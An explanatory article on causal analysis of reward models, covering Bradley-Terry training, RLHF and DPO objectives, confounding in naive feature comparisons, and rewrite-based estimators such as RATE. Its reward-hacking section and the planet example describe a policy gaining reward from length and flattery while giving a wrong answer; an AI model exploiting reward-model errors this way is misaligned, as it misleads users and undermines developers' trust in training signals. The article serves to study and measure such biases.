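# Causal analysis of reward models and their sensitivity to superficial features

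## What reward models are and how their scores are used

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, the reward, meant to represent how good the answer is. Developers of language models use it in place of human judges because a single training run may require scores for about a million answers, too many for people to read. The reward model is usually a language model that developers have fine-tuned, or trained further, to score answers. Causal analysis of reward models studies how much the reward changes when one feature of an answer, such as its length or tone, changes and the rest stays the same. This matters because training makes the features that raise the reward more common in the language model's answers.

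Reward models came into wide use with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method OpenAI used to train the first ChatGPT. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, revised November 2026) describes RLHF as one of three ways to train a language model after it has learned to predict text. In instruction tuning, the model imitates example answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks each answer, for instance by comparing a calculated result with the known one. RLHF is for cases where quality is a matter of judgment. Lambert gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish. A reader may well prefer one, but there is no correct answer to check them against. Developers also combine these methods. The last training stage of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, used both verifiable rewards and scores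 from reward models.

### Why developers collect comparisons

Training a model to imitate good answers written by people is simpler than training it on comparisons, but it has two weaknesses. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), who trained models at OpenAI to summarise posts from the forum site Reddit, describe them in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. Imitation training does not distinguish a serious error, such as an invented fact, from a trivial one, such as picking a different synonym. It also pushes the model towards every human example, including the poor ones. Comparisons are also easier for people to provide because, as Lambert observes, telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. Stiennon and colleagues trace the approach, which is older than chatbots, to "learning to rank", a field in which engineers trained search engines partly on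 the results that users clicked.

Each preference pair in the data consists of two answers to one prompt, with a label showing which was preferred. In the summarisation project, a labeller saw a Reddit post with two summaries and picked the better one. The summaries came from several sources, including the current model, its starting version and the person who wrote the post. The team released 64,832 such comparisons. OpenAI later sped up collection for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, by having labellers rank four to nine answers to a prompt at once, as *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes. A ranking of K answers yields K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so nine answers yield 36. Pairs from one ranking are closely related, and when the team shuffled them into the data, the reward model overfitted, meaning it learned the particular examples at the expense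 of the general pattern. The team therefore kept all the pairs from a prompt together in one training step.

A label marks one answer as better than another, but both may be wrong. Some labelling interfaces let labellers rate how strongly they prefer an answer, on a scale of up to eight points, but developers commonly reduce the rating to a plain choice before training. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and in the summarisation project the researchers themselves agreed on 73% of comparisons. This disagreement limits how accurately reward models can predict labels. InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of labellers whose data they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other labellers with 69.6%. Many labels now come from a language model instead of a person, though Lambert notes that the balance between the two in the latest models is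 not public.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Training needs a rule that connects labels to scores. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. For a prompt x, two answers y₁ and y₂ and a reward r, it gives

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%. A gap of 1 between the scores gives about 73%, a gap of 2 about 88% and a gap of 3 about 95%. The gap is the logarithm of the odds, so each further point multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7.

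To build the reward model, developers take a language model and replace its last layer, which normally predicts the next piece of text, with one that outputs a single number. The model then scores the chosen answer y_c and the rejected answer y_r of each pair, and training adjusts its parameters to lower

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)).

The loss is 0.31 when the chosen answer's reward is 1 higher than the rejected answer's, and 1.31 when it is 1 lower. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. The formula has no term for correctness or clarity, so anything in the text that helps predict the label lowers the loss, regardless of why the labeller chose that answer.

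The model is an approximation. Each answer gets one number, so the scores must be transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, A has to beat C. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out that real preferences break both this rule and the assumption that only the reward gap matters.

A further property limits what any score can mean. Add to every reward an amount b(x) that depends only on the prompt, and it cancels:

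[r(x, y₁) + b(x)] − [r(x, y₂) + b(x)] = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂).

One reward model may score two answers 2 and 1, while another scores them 102 and 101. Both models predict a 73% chance that the first answer is preferred, so they have the same loss, and no number of preference pairs can distinguish the two models. A score of 5 therefore means nothing by itself, and it doesn't show that an answer is better than one that scored 3 on a different prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes a reward model as "not an absolute measurement device". Developers do fix a zero point. For example, Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written summaries averaged 0. But a single shift applies equally to all prompts, so it doesn't change the offsets between prompts that training happened to produce.

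Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, frame the problem in terms of causal inference and reach the same conclusion. Preference data can be used to recover the difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt, but not the absolute reward a person assigns to either answer. Recovering the difference requires certain conditions, including that no unrecorded factor influences both which texts people see and which they prefer. Comparing an answer with an altered version of itself requires only the difference in reward, since the prompt is the same and b(x) cancels.

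### What developers do with the score

The use with the largest consequences is reinforcement learning. The language model in training, which researchers call the policy and write as π, answers a prompt. The reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, π_ref. In the form that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give, the policy should maximise

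E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π(y|x) ‖ π_ref(y|x)).

The first term is the average reward over prompts and the policy's answers to them. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and it is zero when the two agree. The number β sets how strongly this movement is penalized. Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty to discourage the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep its answers close to those on which the reward model was trained.

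The objective has an exact solution. The best possible policy is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to 1. Each answer keeps its starting probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Take two answers that the starting model is equally likely to give, with rewards one point apart. At β = 1 the higher-scoring answer ends up 2.7 times as likely as the other. At β = 0.1 it ends up about 22,000 times as likely. Actual training only approximates this optimum, but the formula shows how a modest difference in score can become a near certainty in behaviour.

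The prompt-only shift cancels here too, because it multiplies the weight of every answer to the prompt by the same factor, exp(b(x)/β), which Z(x) divides out. The scale of the rewards still matters, because multiplying every reward by a constant c has the same effect as dividing β by c. Two reward models that order every pair of answers identically can therefore produce different policies, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) stress in *Reward Bias Substitution*.

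Best-of-n selection samples n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward, without changing the policy. Lambert notes that related techniques are common in the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which use extra computation on each query. If developers then fine-tune the model on the winning answers, the procedure becomes rejection sampling, typically with 10 to 30 or more candidates per prompt. When the system keeps one winner per prompt, only the order of the scores within that prompt matters, so stretching or shifting the scale doesn't change the result.

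Developers also use rewards to rank answers from different sources, or to rank the models that wrote them. The InstructGPT team chose among versions of its supervised model by their reward scores on held-out prompts. Two members of the team also spent an hour each trying out introductory texts to place before GPT-3's prompts, and the team chose the text that earned the highest reward. Average rewards are comparable across models only if every model answers the same prompts, because otherwise the b(x) terms don't cancel.

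Rafailov and colleagues' direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the same preference pairs without a separate reward model. Solving the closed form above for the reward gives β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt and so cancels within each pair. DPO uses this implicit reward in the Bradley-Terry loss and optimises the policy directly.

### Reward hacking

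All of these uses favour answers with a high score, but the score is only a proxy for quality. Reward hacking means gaining reward by exploiting errors in the reward model instead of giving better answers. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition, in which optimising an imperfect proxy reward leads to poor performance on the true reward, which is what the designers wanted. They call a proxy unhackable if raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. Over the set of all policies that choose their actions with some randomness, this holds only if one of the two rewards is constant, and therefore useless as a guide.

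*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a later definition of reward hacking, relative to a base policy. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour, and hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy. This definition suits language models because a reward model can be accurate on the starting model's answers and lose that accuracy as training changes the policy. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* reports that heavy optimisation eventually made the Reddit summaries worse.

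### A short correct answer and a long wrong one

Suppose a user asks which planet has the shortest day. One answer is ten words long: "Jupiter. It turns on its axis in about ten hours." The other is 150 words long. It opens with a compliment on the question, names Mercury, explains under three headings that planets near the Sun must spin faster, and ends with a confident summary. The second answer is badly wrong, since a day on Mercury lasts about 176 Earth days.

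A reward model might give 2 points for a correct answer plus 0.02 points for every word. The short, correct answer then gets 2.2 and the long, wrong one gets 3.0. The Bradley-Terry formula then implies that people prefer the wrong answer 69% of the time. Best-of-n selection between the two returns the wrong answer. Under the penalised objective with β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the wrong answer against the correct one by about 3,000.

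This reward model's scores do depend on correctness. It ranks the correct answer first in every pair where that answer is less than 100 words shorter than the other, so its accuracy would look respectable on many preference datasets. Length and flattery are well-known features that can sway a score in this way, and they often occur alongside real merits such as detail or courtesy. We cannot tell from the scores of 2.2 and 3.0 how much of each came from the facts and how much from the word count.

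## Why a correlation with reward is not the effect of a feature

The obvious way to find out whether a reward model favours long answers is to score a collection of answers and compare the average reward of the long ones with that of the short ones. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, call this the naive method. Let W be 1 for an answer that has the feature and 0 for one that lacks it, with n₁ answers of the first kind and n₀ of the second. Then

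naive difference = (1/n₁) Σ R(x, y) over answers with W = 1 − (1/n₀) Σ R(x, y) over answers with W = 0.

The calculation needs only labels and scores, and it correctly describes how much higher the long answers in the audit data score, but it doesn't show that length causes the difference. Reber and colleagues give the example of a dataset in which the most negative answers also contain more typos and sloppier formatting. A reward model that penalises typos but doesn't respond to sentiment would seem, on the naive measure, to penalise negativity. Collecting more answers of the same kind doesn't help, because it only makes the estimate of the correlation more precise.

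### Potential outcomes

Causal inference defines an effect by comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Each answer has two possible versions, Y(1) with the feature and Y(0) without it, which are otherwise identical. Statisticians call these potential outcomes. The feature's effect on that answer's score is R(x, Y(1)) − R(x, Y(0)).

One of the two versions is the answer in the audit data. The other is usually a text that nobody wrote. This lack of a second version to compare is known as the fundamental problem of causal inference. In medicine the problem is permanent, because a patient who took a drug cannot also have gone without it. A reward model can score any text, so the only obstacle is that the second version has not been written. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) makes the same point about neural networks in general, which are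 deterministic and fully open to inspection.

Effects differ from answer to answer, so researchers report averages. Three are in common use:

- over all answers: ATE = E[R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0))]
- over answers that have the feature: ATT = E[R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0)) | W = 1]
- over answers that lack it: ATU = E[R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0)) | W = 0]

The abbreviations stand for the average treatment effect, the effect on the treated and the effect on the untreated, terms that come from medical trials. The ATE is the average of the other two, weighted by how many answers have the feature and how many lack it.

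### A worked example

Suppose 80 of 100 long answers are correct, and 40 of 100 short ones. Perhaps the writers who knew the subject also wrote more. Knowledge of the subject is then a confounder, because it affects an answer's length and, through correctness, its score.

Suppose a reward model gives every correct answer 2 points and every wrong one 0. Long answers average 1.6 points and short ones 0.8, a naive difference of 0.8. But the effect of length is 0 under all three definitions, because padding or trimming an answer without affecting its correctness doesn't change its score.

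Now suppose that a second reward model adds 0.5 points for length, but only to correct answers.

| Answers | Number | Score if long | Score if short | Effect of length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, correct | 80 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Long, wrong | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Short, correct | 40 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Short, wrong | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average effect of length is 0.3 over all 200 answers, 0.4 over the long ones and 0.2 over the short ones. The long answers now average 2.0 and the short ones still average 0.8, so the naive difference is 1.2, four times the average effect. Of that difference, 0.4 is the effect of length on the long answers. The other 0.8 is how much higher the long answers would have scored even at the shorter length, because more of them are correct.

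Confounding can also reverse the sign of the naive difference. If 40 of the long answers and 80 of the short ones were correct, the same reward model would give the long answers an average of 1.0 and the short ones 1.6. The difference would be −0.6, although length never lowers a score.

Which of the three averages to use depends on the purpose. A developer who wants to know what the existing long answers gain from their length needs the 0.4, while one worried that a policy will start padding its short answers needs the 0.2. Reber and colleagues see no reason to expect the averages to be equal in general.

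They also tested the naive measure by treating a sentiment classifier, which estimates how likely a film review is to be positive, as a reward model. Length should barely affect its scores. They drew eleven sets of reviews in which length and sentiment were increasingly correlated. In the first set, half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones were long; in the last, all of the positive reviews and none of the negative ones were. The classifier was the same throughout, but the naive estimate of length's effect changed sharply with the correlation. Their own estimator, which compares rewritten answers with rewrites of those rewrites, stayed near zero.

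### Regression adjustment

Regression adjustment tries to recover the effect from existing answers. The analyst lists the other features that might matter, labels every answer for them and fits a formula such as

R = a + b · long + c · correct + error.

The coefficient b then compares long and short answers that are equally correct. For the first reward model in the example, least squares gives c = 2 and b = 0, which is right. For the second it gives b = 0.32, which matches none of the three averages. The formula allows only one effect of length, but this reward model has one effect for correct answers and another for wrong ones. Least squares averages the two, with weights that depend on how evenly each group divides into long and short answers. Adding a term for long × correct fixes this. The analyst can then predict every answer's score at both lengths and average the differences, which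 gives the correct values of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2.

This works only if the list of features is complete. Suppose the first reward model also deducts 1 point for typos, which occur in 40% of the short answers and 10% of the long ones, regardless of correctness. An analyst who records correctness but not typos will estimate that length adds 0.3 points, although it still adds nothing. The analyst cannot tell from the regression output that a feature is missing.

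The data must also include answers that have one feature without the other. If every long answer were correct and every short one wrong, the long answers would average 2 and the short ones 0. The data would fit equally well whether the 2 points were credited to correctness, to length or half to each. Statisticians call this a lack of overlap, and the last of the eleven sets of film reviews has the same defect. Adding features to the list to avoid missing a confounder makes overlap harder to achieve. Twenty yes-or-no features have more than a million combinations, and no dataset will contain most of them, so the regression's estimates for the missing combinations depend on its assumed formula.

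### The causal question in text classifiers

Researchers worked on these problems with text classifiers before they turned to reward models. In *CausaLM*, Feder, Oved and colleagues (2020) consider a classifier that labels news articles as positive or negative. If its labels correlate with mentions of a particular politician, it may be politically biased. But commentators also choose different adjectives for politicians they like and dislike, and the classifier may be responding only to the adjectives. To find out, the researchers would have needed a second version of each article, about someone else but otherwise unchanged. Text generators of the time could not reliably write one, so the team altered the classifier's internal representation of the text instead.

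The classifier used BERT, a language model that converts a text into lists of numbers. The team gave a copy of BERT further training with two additional tasks. In one, a small network tries to detect the concept under study, such as adjectives, from those numbers, and BERT's parameters change so as to make it fail. In the other, a network tries to detect a control concept, a possible confounder, and BERT's parameters change so as to help it succeed. The training loss is

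loss = L(language tasks) + L(control concept) − λ · L(concept under study),

where λ sets how strongly training pushes BERT to forget. The team then trained one classifier on the original representation and one on the altered representation. The average gap between their predictions on the same texts is the estimated effect.

Feder and colleagues checked the estimates by editing texts mechanically. They deleted all the adjectives from product and film reviews, and they swapped names and pronouns in template sentences about people's moods. Deleting the adjectives shifted the sentiment classifier's probabilities by 0.397 on average, while CausaLM estimated 0.385 and the naive measure 0.01. When they selected data in which adjectives correlated strongly with positive labels, the shift was 0.634, CausaLM's estimate was 0.603 and the naive measure's was 0.126. For gender, with almost no correlation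 in the data, the true shift was 0.086 and CausaLM estimated 0.125. A rival method that removed gender from the representation without protecting any control concept estimated 0.313.

Confounding explains only part of the naive measure's inaccuracy. The reference figure averages the size of the change in each text, regardless of direction, while the naive measure subtracts one group average from another. Deleting adjectives probably makes a glowing review less positive and a scathing one less negative, and these opposite changes cancel in a difference of averages. This would explain a naive estimate of 0.01 in data where adjectives and labels were almost uncorrelated.

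CausaLM also has limitations. Someone must draw a causal graph, a diagram of which concepts influence which, to choose the control concepts, and the data alone cannot show that the graph is right. The method also needs the classifier's training data, and it compares two separately trained classifiers, which is not quite the same as changing the input to a single classifier.

#### Edited restaurant reviews

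For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers write counterfactual versions of 2,299 restaurant reviews. Each edit changed the description of one aspect: food, service, ambiance or noise. Given a review that praised the lobster and the decor but complained of a rude waiter, a worker might make the lobster terrible and leave the rest alone. The originals and edits totalled 15,089 texts. Five people labelled each text for every aspect, and five gave it an overall rating from one to five stars. In 99% of the edits, the majority label for the edited aspect matched the one the worker was aiming for.

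Because people rated both versions, we can compare how much an aspect matters to readers and to a classifier. Changing the food from bad to good raised the human rating by 1.84 stars on average and a BERT classifier's predicted rating by 1.90. For noise, the effects were 0.72 and 0.75. Abraham and colleagues describe the two sets of effects as well aligned. The classifier ranked the four aspects in the same order as people did, but it gave too much weight to service (1.42 stars, compared with 0.98 for people) and ambiance (1.27, compared with 0.93).

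The team then used the edits to test methods that predict such effects without access to the edits. One method, simple matching, predicts what bad food would do to a review's score by finding another real review with bad food and otherwise the same aspects, then taking the difference in score. The table gives the errors for the five-star BERT classifier. The last column combines direction and size.

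| Method | Error in direction | Error in size | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| Regression adjustment | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Naive difference | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| CausaLM | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| Random guess | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.94 |

Regression adjustment beat the naive difference on all three measures, as theory suggests. CausaLM, which had done well on its own data, estimated the size of effects no better than random guessing. It was at a disadvantage because it can only estimate the effect of removing a concept, and many of the edits turned praise into complaint or the reverse. Conditions also favoured matching and regression, because four known aspects explain much of a restaurant's rating and a classifier can label them. Nobody has a comparable short list for answers to arbitrary questions.

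Human editing is slow, and two editors with the same goal don't produce the same text. Among 176 pairs of edits of the same review with the same aim, most differed by no more than one star in rating. *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (2023) later reported that edits by language models explain classifiers well. It also improved on CEBaB's matching by training a representation for finding matches. Once language models could write the missing text, there was less reason to work on representations as CausaLM had.

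#### Edited training data

Edited texts can also be used to change a model. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, define a spurious association as one that is due to confounding rather than to a direct or indirect causal path. They asked crowdworkers to make positive film reviews negative and negative ones positive, without unnecessary changes. The film's genre, for instance, stays the same while the label flips, so genre no longer predicts the label when the original and edited reviews are combined.

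A small neural network trained on 1,707 original reviews classified 79.3% of original test reviews correctly but only 55.7% of the edited ones, not far above chance. After training on both kinds, it reached about 82% on the originals and 92% on the edits. BERT had less room to improve. When trained only on original reviews, its accuracy was 87.4% on the originals and 82.2% on the edits. Words such as "romantic" and "horror" predicted sentiment in simple linear models trained on the original reviews, but not in those trained on the combined data. The benefit mostly extended to other kinds of text. On Amazon product reviews, the small network scored 82.7% after training on the combined data, compared with 65.9% after training on the same number of original reviews.

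This method is weak because editors change only what occurs to them. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) illustrates this with sentence pairs in which a model must judge whether the first sentence implies the second. If the first describes two children eating pizza, an editor can make the second false by changing "eating" to "drinking". A model trained on many such edits learns to rely on verbs and misses a change from "two" children to "three". Genuine features that no editor changes appear in texts with both labels, just as spurious ones do, so the model learns to ignore them too.

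Joshi and He work this out for a linear model in which the genuine and spurious features each carry a total signal of 1. If the edited features carry less than about 0.77 of the genuine signal, training on edited data gives a larger error than training on the original data alone. Their experiments gave a similar result. A model trained on edits that only insert words got 55% of cases involving negation right, compared with 69% for a model trained on the same number of ordinary examples. The crowdworkers' edits also strengthened two known biases in the data, towards overlapping words and towards negation.

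A correlation in the training data, like one in the audit data, is not a reliable guide to which features a model uses. In *UNMASK*, for example, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) report that the word "never" is associated with the label "contradiction" in a large set of sentence pairs, with an odds ratio of 2.86. To test whether models trained on those pairs depend on such features, they edited each feature out and checked whether the predicted probability fell. This confirmed nine of ten candidate features for BERT but only six for RoBERTa, a similar model trained on the same pairs, so the two models relied on different features despite seeing the same correlations. Ravuru and Srivastava also looked for suspicious correlations in data used to test reward models, but they did not apply the editing test to a reward model.

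### From classifiers to reward models

The definitions of the three average effects apply to any model that turns text into a number. The methods for estimating them need more care, starting with the scale. A classifier's probability runs from 0 to 1, and a shift of 0.4 means the same for every text. A reward contains the arbitrary offset b(x), which cancels in the causal effect. The naive difference usually compares answers to different prompts, and it therefore includes the term

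E[b(X) | W = 1] − E[b(X) | W = 0].

If a reward model scores all programming answers 3 points higher than all trivia answers, and programming answers are mostly long, much of that gap will look like an effect of length. Two reward models that agree on every comparison between answers to the same prompt can therefore show very different naive differences in reward between long and short answers. Regression and matching have the same problem unless they compare answers to the same prompt, and many datasets have only one or two answers per prompt.

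Effects are also hard to compare across reward models because the models can use different scales. If a model fits the Bradley-Terry formula well, an effect of 0.3 means that people should choose the version with the feature about 57% of the time, but not all reward models use that scale. In the examples that Reber and colleagues print, one model scores a review full of typos at −7.6 and the corrected version at −5.6, while another scores most answers around 0.1, with differences of a few hundredths. They therefore report effects in standard deviations, which makes models easier to compare. But a standard deviation taken over answers to many prompts also includes the arbitrary offsets between prompts, so a model with large offsets could appear less sensitive than another with the same preferences.

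Many features of interest depend on the prompt as well as the answer. Whether a review praises the food is plain from the review alone. But Reber and colleagues point out that a recipe is helpful in reply to a question about cooking and useless in reply to one about history, so they write the feature as W(x, y), a property of the prompt and answer together. An editor or a labelling program must then see both. Classifier research offers a partial precedent, in which Kaushik and colleagues edited one sentence of a pair and kept the other fixed. A network that saw only the second sentence of each pair classified 69% of the original test pairs correctly, so a model could do much of that task without reading the first. A feature's effect can also vary with the prompt. If length adds 0.6 points to the reward where users ask for an explanation and subtracts 0.6 where they ask for one word, the average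 effect over equal numbers of both prompts is zero, although the reward model is sensitive to length on every prompt.

A harder problem is that no correct score exists to show how large a difference in reward should be. The actual difference between two texts can be measured exactly, and the only doubt is whether the texts differ in just the intended feature. Abraham and colleagues could say that their classifier overweighted service because people had given both versions of each review a star rating. People who compare answers don't assign rewards, so their judgments don't provide a similar standard for a reward model.

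Human choices between an answer and its edited version could supply a substitute. If people chose the longer version 57% of the time, an effect of about 0.3 would match their preference, and an effect of 1 would exceed it. This requires new comparisons, because existing preference data can be confounded in the same way as scores. Training on edited data is also harder when the edit doesn't determine the correct label. An editor who turns a positive review negative knows the new label, but one who lengthens an answer has to decide whether the longer version should win, lose or tie. Training for counterfactual invariance requires a tie, since it aims to keep the score fixed when the feature changes.

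Finally, developers will train policies to raise the reward model's score, and a policy in training changes its answers in whatever way raises the reward, so the audit data stop being representative of those answers. Classifiers are also used on unfamiliar text, which is why Kaushik and colleagues tested theirs on text from Amazon, Twitter and Yelp, but the people who wrote that text were not trying to influence the classifier. The second reward model in the example has an average length effect of 0.3 when 60% of answers are correct. If training made 90% of them correct, the average would rise to 0.45 with no change in the reward model.

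An average effect also does not show which answers optimisation will change. Under the penalised objective with β = 0.1, the 0.5-point gap for correct answers multiplies the odds of the long version by about 150, while the odds for wrong answers do not change. Reber and colleagues therefore list the link between measured sensitivity and a fine-tuned model's behaviour as an open question.

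## Measuring a feature's effect by rewriting answers

The audit data contain only one version of each answer, but a language model can write the other. Reber and colleagues used GPT-4o to do this for thousands of film reviews, forum posts and chatbot answers. They instructed it to change each text to the other value of W by adding or removing the feature. For sentiment, the instruction is "Adjust this response so it's {W}, but change *nothing* else", with the desired sentiment in place of {W}. The reward model scores both versions as answers to the same prompt, and the difference between the scores estimates the feature's effect. Two rounds of rewriting for 25,000 film reviews cost about $60.

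Finding a rewriting instruction that works takes trial and error. GPT-4o often answered texts phrased as questions, so the team added an explicit instruction to rewrite them instead. Models with safety training tended not to follow instructions to make answers less helpful. Some texts also have no clear value for the feature being changed. In one reply, a chatbot asked whether the user wanted clothes folded so that they were "always the same size", and two rewrites for sentiment changed the phrase to "annoyingly the same size". The instruction's wording also determines what the experiment measures. If the instruction is only to make an answer "more helpful", the result depends on how the rewriter interprets helpfulness. Adding a request for more relevant information makes the experiment measure something narrower.

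### What else the rewriter changes

A language model rewrites a text by generating all of it again, so it can make unrequested changes anywhere, whereas a human editor can change a single word. GPT-4o corrected typos, tidied lists, removed stray HTML tags and made informal posts slightly more formal, whichever feature it was supposed to change. When told to lengthen the question "When was the last time you compared an Orc IRL to WoW?", it also spelled out both abbreviations, and it kept them spelled out when told to shorten the question again. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), which uses rewrites as training data, calls ideal counterfactuals of text intractable and relies on approximations.

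These side effects can swamp the effect under study. In an example from Reber and colleagues, the original review has the feature and is full of typos, and the reward model gives it −7.6. The rewrite lacks the feature but also lacks the typos, and it scores −5.6. The estimated effect of the feature is therefore

−7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0.

The feature appears to cost 2 points, but the typos could account for the whole difference.

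### Comparing a rewrite with its own rewrite

RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators) solves this by comparing two rewrites with each other, leaving out the original. GPT-4o changes the feature to produce the first rewrite, then changes it back to produce the second. The second rewrite therefore has the same value of the feature as the original, but GPT-4o has rewritten it, as it has the first. In the example, both rewrites score −5.6, so the estimated effect is 0.

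Write Re(y, w) for the rewrite of answer y that sets the feature to w. The estimated effect for one answer is

- if the original has the feature: R(x, Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(x, Re(y, 0))
- if the original lacks it: R(x, Re(y, 1)) − R(x, Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

Each difference is the score of the version with the feature minus the score of the version without it. Averaging the first line over the answers that have the feature estimates the ATT, averaging the second over the other answers estimates the ATU, and combining the two estimates the ATE. A judge that compares two answers instead of scoring each one receives the same pair of rewrites as its two answers.

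To show when this works, Reber and colleagues divide the properties of a text into three kinds. W is the feature under study. Z is everything rewriting leaves unchanged, such as the topic and the language. ξ (xi) is everything rewriting may change by accident, such as spelling and word choice. They also make two assumptions.

1. The accidental properties make a separate contribution to the reward, which adds to the rest: R = A(x, W, Z) + B(x, ξ).
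2. Every rewrite draws its accidental properties from the same distribution, whether it adds the feature or removes it.

For an answer that has the feature, the difference between the second rewrite and the first is

A(x, 1, Z) − A(x, 0, Z) + B(x, ξ₂) − B(x, ξ₁).

The first two terms are the causal effect. By the second assumption, the last two terms have the same expected value, so they cancel on average. With a single rewrite, the last two terms would be B(x, ξ) − B(x, ξ₁), where ξ describes the original, including its typos. These terms need not cancel on average.

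The theorem that follows requires bounded rewards and independently sampled answers, some with the feature and some without. Under these conditions all three estimates are unbiased, meaning correct on average, and their error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so quadrupling the number of answers halves it. Unlike regression adjustment, the estimates don't require anyone to list or label the confounders. The feature's effect may also depend on anything in Z, so the theorem would cover the reward model from the previous section that gives a length bonus only to correct answers, provided the rewriter never turns a correct answer into a wrong one.

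### Cases that break the assumptions

A second rewrite can introduce an error that the first one did not have. Suppose a reward model gives 1 point for helpfulness and 0.5 for headings, and a rewriter adds headings whenever it makes an answer more helpful and removes them whenever it makes an answer less helpful. A helpful answer without headings loses 1 point in the first rewrite, which makes it unhelpful, and gains 1.5 in the second, which makes it helpful again and adds headings. RATE compares the two rewrites and gives an effect of 1.5, while comparing the original with the first rewrite gives the correct value of 1.

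The formulas show how different unintended changes affect each estimate. Each entry in the table is the error, in points of reward.

| Unintended change | One rewrite, answers with the feature | One rewrite, answers without it | Two rewrites, answers with the feature | Two rewrites, answers without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every rewrite gains p points | −p | +p | 0 | 0 |
| Only rewrites that add the feature gain h points | 0 | +h | +h | +h |
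| Only second rewrites gain q points | 0 | 0 | +q | −q |

The theorem covers the top row. The headings belong in the middle row, where RATE has the same error in both groups, so averaging cannot remove it. The bottom row describes a rewriter that polishes a text further on each pass. The resulting error cancels in the overall average if the two groups are the same size, but it makes equal effects on the treated and the untreated look different.

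Rewriters seem to be better at adding a property than at removing one. *RewardExplainer* (2026) had two language models grade rewrites of 50 pairs of answers from 1 to 10, with high scores for minimal edits that changed the intended property and preserved the rest. Rewrites made with plain instructions averaged 9.38 when adding a property and 7.97 when removing one. This difference casts doubt on the assumption that unintended changes are alike in both directions, though it doesn't show that those changes affect the reward.

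The additivity assumption fails if typos change the size of the feature's effect. For example, a reward model might give 0.5 points for length, but only to text without typos. On answers full of typos, the true effect of length is then 0. But the rewriter removes the typos on the first pass, so RATE compares two clean rewrites and gives 0.5. In such cases RATE measures the effect of length on text in the rewriter's style rather than on the audit data. This may still be useful to a developer, since the policy's answers are also written by a language model.

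#### Content that does not come back

A second rewrite cannot always restore what the first one removed. Reber and colleagues give the example of an answer that lists five hit songs of the early 2000s. The first rewrite, meant to be less helpful, is a single line, "Here are some songs from the 2000s." The second was supposed to make the answer helpful again, but GPT-4o wrote only a warmer introduction and did not restore the songs. ArmoRM, a public reward model, scored the three versions 0.102, 0.059 and 0.068. The estimated effect of helpfulness is therefore 0.043 when the first rewrite is compared with the original, but 0.009 when it is compared with the second rewrite.

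The paper's appendix gives scores for eight helpful answers from the same experiment, including this one. Their average effect is 0.038 with one rewrite and 0.001 with two. Lost content is a more likely cause of this gap than GPT-4o's polish, because polish would make the single-rewrite figure the lower of the two for answers that have the feature (see the top row of the table). Eight answers are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest that RATE can badly underestimate how much a reward model responds to helpfulness.

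This problem is worse when the rewriter can't see the question. Reber and colleagues gave GPT-4o only the answer, and they list this as a limitation for complex features such as helpfulness. One prompt's complete answer was "Horse racing", and GPT-4o's less helpful version was a full sentence explaining the sport. GPT-4o rewrote another answer, about treatments for anxiety, as "There are pills and talking." When told to improve that version, it replied with a request for more details.

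### Tests with a known answer

Nobody knows a feature's true effect on a real reward model, so Reber and colleagues also built cases where they knew the effect or could reasonably assume it. In one, they added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel and left the other reviews clean. The feature they studied was whether a review begins with a vowel, which should not affect its quality. The rewriter only needed to rephrase the opening, but it tended to correct spelling too.

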